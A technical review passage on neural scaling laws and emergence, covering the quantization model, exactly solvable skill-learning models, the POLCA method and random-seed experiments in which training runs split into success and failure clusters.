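Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on 500 versions of the sparse parity problem, in which a network must learn which few bits of its input determine the answer. Extra input bits specified which version to solve, and the frequencies of the versions followed a power law with α = 0.4. On each version the loss stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all 500 fell roughly as a power law.

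The loss fell faster than the theory predicted. If the time to learn a version were inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss would have fallen with training steps with an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent, and notes that the inverse relationship holds only for the simplest training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent. In its alternative, the Domino model, the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training time. For these parities, that would give an exponent of 0.4, which is closer to the measured value.

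The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Across the six smaller models, average loss fell by about 17 per cent for each tenfold increase in parameters (an exponent of 0.083). They left out the largest model because it did not fit the trend. The loss dropped at one particular model size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. They suppose that predicting most tokens therefore draws on several quanta.

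That explanation can fit almost any smooth curve, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat scaling as smooth throughout. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

To look for the quanta themselves, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those for which training would change the weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one containing numbers that each continued a sequence. According to the theory, group size should fall as a power of rank, with an exponent of about 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Agreement within that margin means little, because the two exponents imply very different scaling laws. A tenfold increase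 in parameters would cut the excess loss by 17 per cent if the exponent were 1.08 and by 42 per cent if it were 1.24. On the parity tasks, where the true exponent was 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1.

Liu and colleagues, who tracked the order in which language models learn simple and composite tasks, object that the groups often do not correspond to recognisable skills, and that the theory treats quanta as independent although some may build on others. Other theories also predict a power-law loss, so it is not strong evidence for quanta. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses measurable properties of text, such as how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance, to predict how fast loss falls as training data increases. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses the structure of the data to derive the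 power-law distribution of subtasks that Michaud and colleagues had assumed, but suggests that networks learn these subtasks gradually and in parallel.

### A solvable version with gradual skills

The quantization model assumes that skills appear abruptly but does not derive this from how networks train. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supply such a derivation for the parity tasks. Their model receives each skill as a ready-made function and only has to learn how strongly to use it. That strength is the product of two weights, as in the two-layer linear networks that Saxe and colleagues solved, so it follows the same S-shaped curve. As a share of its final value, the strength of skill k after training time T is

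rₖ(T) = 1 ÷ [1 + (1/r₀ − 1) × exp(−c × pₖ × T)]

where r₀ is the starting share, pₖ is the skill's frequency and c is a constant that includes the learning rate. A skill that is half as common takes twice as long to appear, and its rise also lasts twice as long.

The table shows when skills reach 10 and 90 per cent of full strength for r₀ = 0.001 and α = 0.6, with c × p₁ set to 1.

| Skill | Frequency relative to the first | Time to 10% | Time to 90% |
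|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| 2nd | 0.33 | 14 | 28 |
| 3rd | 0.17 | 27 | 53 |
| 10th | 0.025 | 187 | 362 |
| 11th | 0.022 | 218 | 422 |

The first skill is nearly complete before the second appears, so the early part of the loss curve has steps. The tenth and eleventh rise almost together, and later skills overlap even more, so the average loss becomes smooth. No skill in this model appears instantly, but each looks sudden because, after a long wait, it rises while training time only about doubles.

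Nam and colleagues compared the model with a two-layer network trained on five parity skills. They fitted one constant to a network trained on a single skill, which learned about 22 times more slowly than the formula predicted because it had to discover the parity function. With that constant, the model predicted when each of the five skills would appear. They also estimated that a network needs about 800 examples and four hidden units for each skill, and used these estimates to make similar predictions for data and network size. At the frequencies in their experiment, getting 800 examples of the most common skill takes about 1,350 training examples in total, and getting 800 of the rarest takes about 17,700.

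The model correctly predicted the order and approximate timing, but not the exact shapes of the curves. Real networks took longer than predicted to reach full strength. They also changed more abruptly as the amount of data grew than the model predicts, which is that half the necessary examples give 29 per cent of full strength. Results for small networks varied widely between runs, perhaps because the initial weights sometimes favoured a rarer skill. The five skills never occurred in the same example, so the experiment could not show how skills interact.

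### Breakthroughs inside a smooth curve

In ordinary training, researchers don't know in advance which skills to measure. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that finds groups of examples whose loss changes together. POLCA splits each token's loss into contributions from movement along different directions in weight space, then groups tokens whose contributions along the same direction follow similar curves during training. A token can belong to several groups if predicting it draws on several skills.

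They tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying, since no group was more than 51 per cent carries. With POLCA, the best group was 97 per cent carries. Giving partial credit for correct digits could therefore make progress in addition look smooth even when the network learns to carry as a separate event.

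Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted groups whose breakthrough began after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. These made up 36 per cent of the POLCA groups and none of the groups from ordinary loss curves. The count overstates the evidence for suddenness because it defines a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gently bending curve has one. The method also discarded, on average, nearly half of the tokens for each direction because their loss rose along it.

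In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups of tokens with a common grammatical role, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The curves for some groups changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens remained smooth. Both models were very small by 2026 standards. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, so it would be difficult to apply to large models.

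### One unit or several

A jump in the score on one task does not show whether the network learned one thing or several. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, studied this with parity tasks whose parts they knew. In the simplest version, a network learned 64 separate tasks that occurred at different frequencies. The loss on each task fell sharply, and the network generally learned the more common tasks first. The average loss fell over a stretch of training 22.6 times as wide as the one for the median task.

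They then built 32 tasks, each from two parities, one private to the task and one shared by all the tasks. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned neither parity can at best predict 1 with a probability of three-quarters, which gives an average loss of 0.81 bits. Once it has learned the private parity, the answer is certain when that parity is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when it is 1, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. When it also learns the shared parity, the loss falls to zero. Minniti and colleagues observed the loss fall in these steps in a trained network, with a pause near 0.5 bits.

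The pause depends on the rule that combines the parts. If the answer were instead the parity of the two parts, knowing only one would not help, and the loss would drop just once, after the network had learned both. A staircase in the loss is therefore good evidence of several units, but a single drop could come from one unit or from several that are useless separately.

The units also depend on the training data. In tasks where one answer could be computed from another, networks generally learned the simpler answer first when both questions were about equally common. When the harder questions were five times as common, the networks learned most of the harder answers first, apparently by computing them directly. In the researchers' theory, the time to learn a unit is proportional to its difficulty given what the network has already learned, and inversely proportional to how often examples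 require it.

Minniti and colleagues also recovered 13 candidate units from a three-layer transformer that learned to write numerals in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. Their method required each unit to be either used or unused in a prediction, but it did not require the network to learn the units suddenly. The units' learning curves still had distinct steps. A smaller model built from these units chose the same next word as the transformer 85 per cent of the time. However, number naming follows a short, known procedure, and Minniti and colleagues leave open whether another training run would produce the same units and whether complex skills develop this way.

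### Hundreds of runs on one addition task

In all these theories, each skill has a predictable place in the order of learning. Zhao and colleagues examined how much chance affects that order by training small transformers on addition, using 200 random seeds for each network size. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote the answer from the last digit to the first, with hints marking each digit's position, because earlier work had found that this helps networks handle longer numbers.

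The smallest networks all failed on the longer sums. At larger sizes, the runs split into low-scoring and high-scoring clusters. As the networks grew, the share of runs with more than 20 per cent accuracy rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common score jumped from low to high once the high-scoring cluster became the larger one.

A simple example shows how this produces jumps in published scaling curves. Suppose that successful runs score 90 per cent and failed runs score 0, and that the chance of success at six increasing model sizes is 0, 10, 30, 50, 80 and 95 per cent. The average score rises steadily from 0 to 86 per cent. But researchers who train one model per size see only scores of 0 or 90. About 65 per cent of them would see a single jump from 0 to 90, though not all at the same size, and about 34 per cent would see the score fall back to 0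 at least once. Some seeds gave smooth curves, which can occur when every run in the series belongs to the same, slowly improving cluster.

The split itself appeared abruptly, when the networks reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeed only at much larger sizes, so a researcher with few runs would place the threshold too high. If 5 per cent of runs succeed at a given size, a researcher needs 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

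Layers and heads come only in whole numbers, which limits how precisely the experiment can show that the onset is abrupt. Going from one head to two, for example, doubles the network's width. An appendix also lists two layers among the settings with the clearest split, which is hard to reconcile with an onset at three layers.

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test questions. The runs still formed two clusters, even though this measure changes continuously with the network's predictions.

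Chance can also make larger networks look worse. On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Accuracy among successful runs rose throughout, so the average dipped because fewer runs succeeded.

### Two rules that compete

A failed run may have learned something else. In another experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Other sentences in the training data, which the network only had to copy, favoured one rule or the other.

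Zhao and colleagues trained networks from 80 random seeds for each setting and tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. When 10 per cent of the copied sentences favoured the correct rule, some runs scored 0 and others between 80 and 100 per cent. When 90 per cent did, the scores of three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70 per cent, apparently because these networks applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks were more consistent but did not always choose the right rule, with most scoring 100 per cent and some scoring 0.

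### Exam questions and the answer format

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights of its final attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They used 80 different random replacements for each mixture.

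| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | MMLU accuracy across runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All runs around or above 25% |

Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so a score near 0 means the model did not answer in the required form. At a share of 10 per cent, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B had no such failures, and all its runs scored around chance or better.

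The split persisted when the researchers measured loss on the exam instead of accuracy. For the smaller model at 10 per cent, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the runs formed a single cluster (p < 0.001). At 5 per cent, the loss showed separate clusters even among runs that all had accuracies near 0. Loss on the training text formed one smooth, nearly symmetrical cluster for the same runs, so the split was specific to the exam.

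### What the clusters imply for the two explanations

Multiplying smoothly varying skills would not normally produce such a split. Suppose a task needs ten skills, and each skill's success rate varies independently between seeds, with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The joint success rate then averages 11 per cent, and about two-thirds of runs fall between 9 and 13 per cent, in a single cluster. If half the runs completely lack one of the ten skills, those runs score 0 and the others still average about 11 per cent. Two clusters therefore suggest that runs acquire some ingredient either completely or not at all.

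An exception would arise if seeds differed so much in their skills that most runs were far below or far above the steep part of the curve. Exact-match scores would then cluster at the bottom and top of the scale. A continuous measure of loss would tend to spread out the failures, so this is a less likely explanation for Zhao and colleagues' results.

On MMLU, training runs appear to learn the answer format either completely or not at all. A run that never learns the format scores about 0, one that learns only the format scores about 25 per cent, and knowledge of the subjects raises the score from there. Both leading explanations then apply in part. The exam requires both format and knowledge, as in the combined-skills account, and learning the format is all-or-nothing, as in the phase-transition account. However, Zhao and colleagues did not look inside the networks, so the clusters do not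 show that learning the format reorganised the representation.

Runs could also form clusters at the end of training even if the ingredient developed gradually in each one. In Nam and colleagues' model, a skill grows smoothly throughout a run, but if the time of its rise varied widely between seeds, most runs would stop well before or well after the rise. The Qwen2.5-0.5B runs lasted only two passes through the data, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

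Partial reinitialisation is also an imperfect substitute for independent training. All 80 runs began with the same pretrained layers and had to recover an ability that the original model already had. The researchers reinitialised the layers that turn internal activity into an answer, so the procedure itself may have made the runs prone to fail on answer format. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, the gap was between 0 and chance, whereas in the rises on MMLU that first drew attention to emergence, models moved from chance to well above it.

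Baherwani and colleagues found random timing in complete training runs of Pythia models, but ten seeds per size are too few to measure accurately how the chance of success changes with scale.
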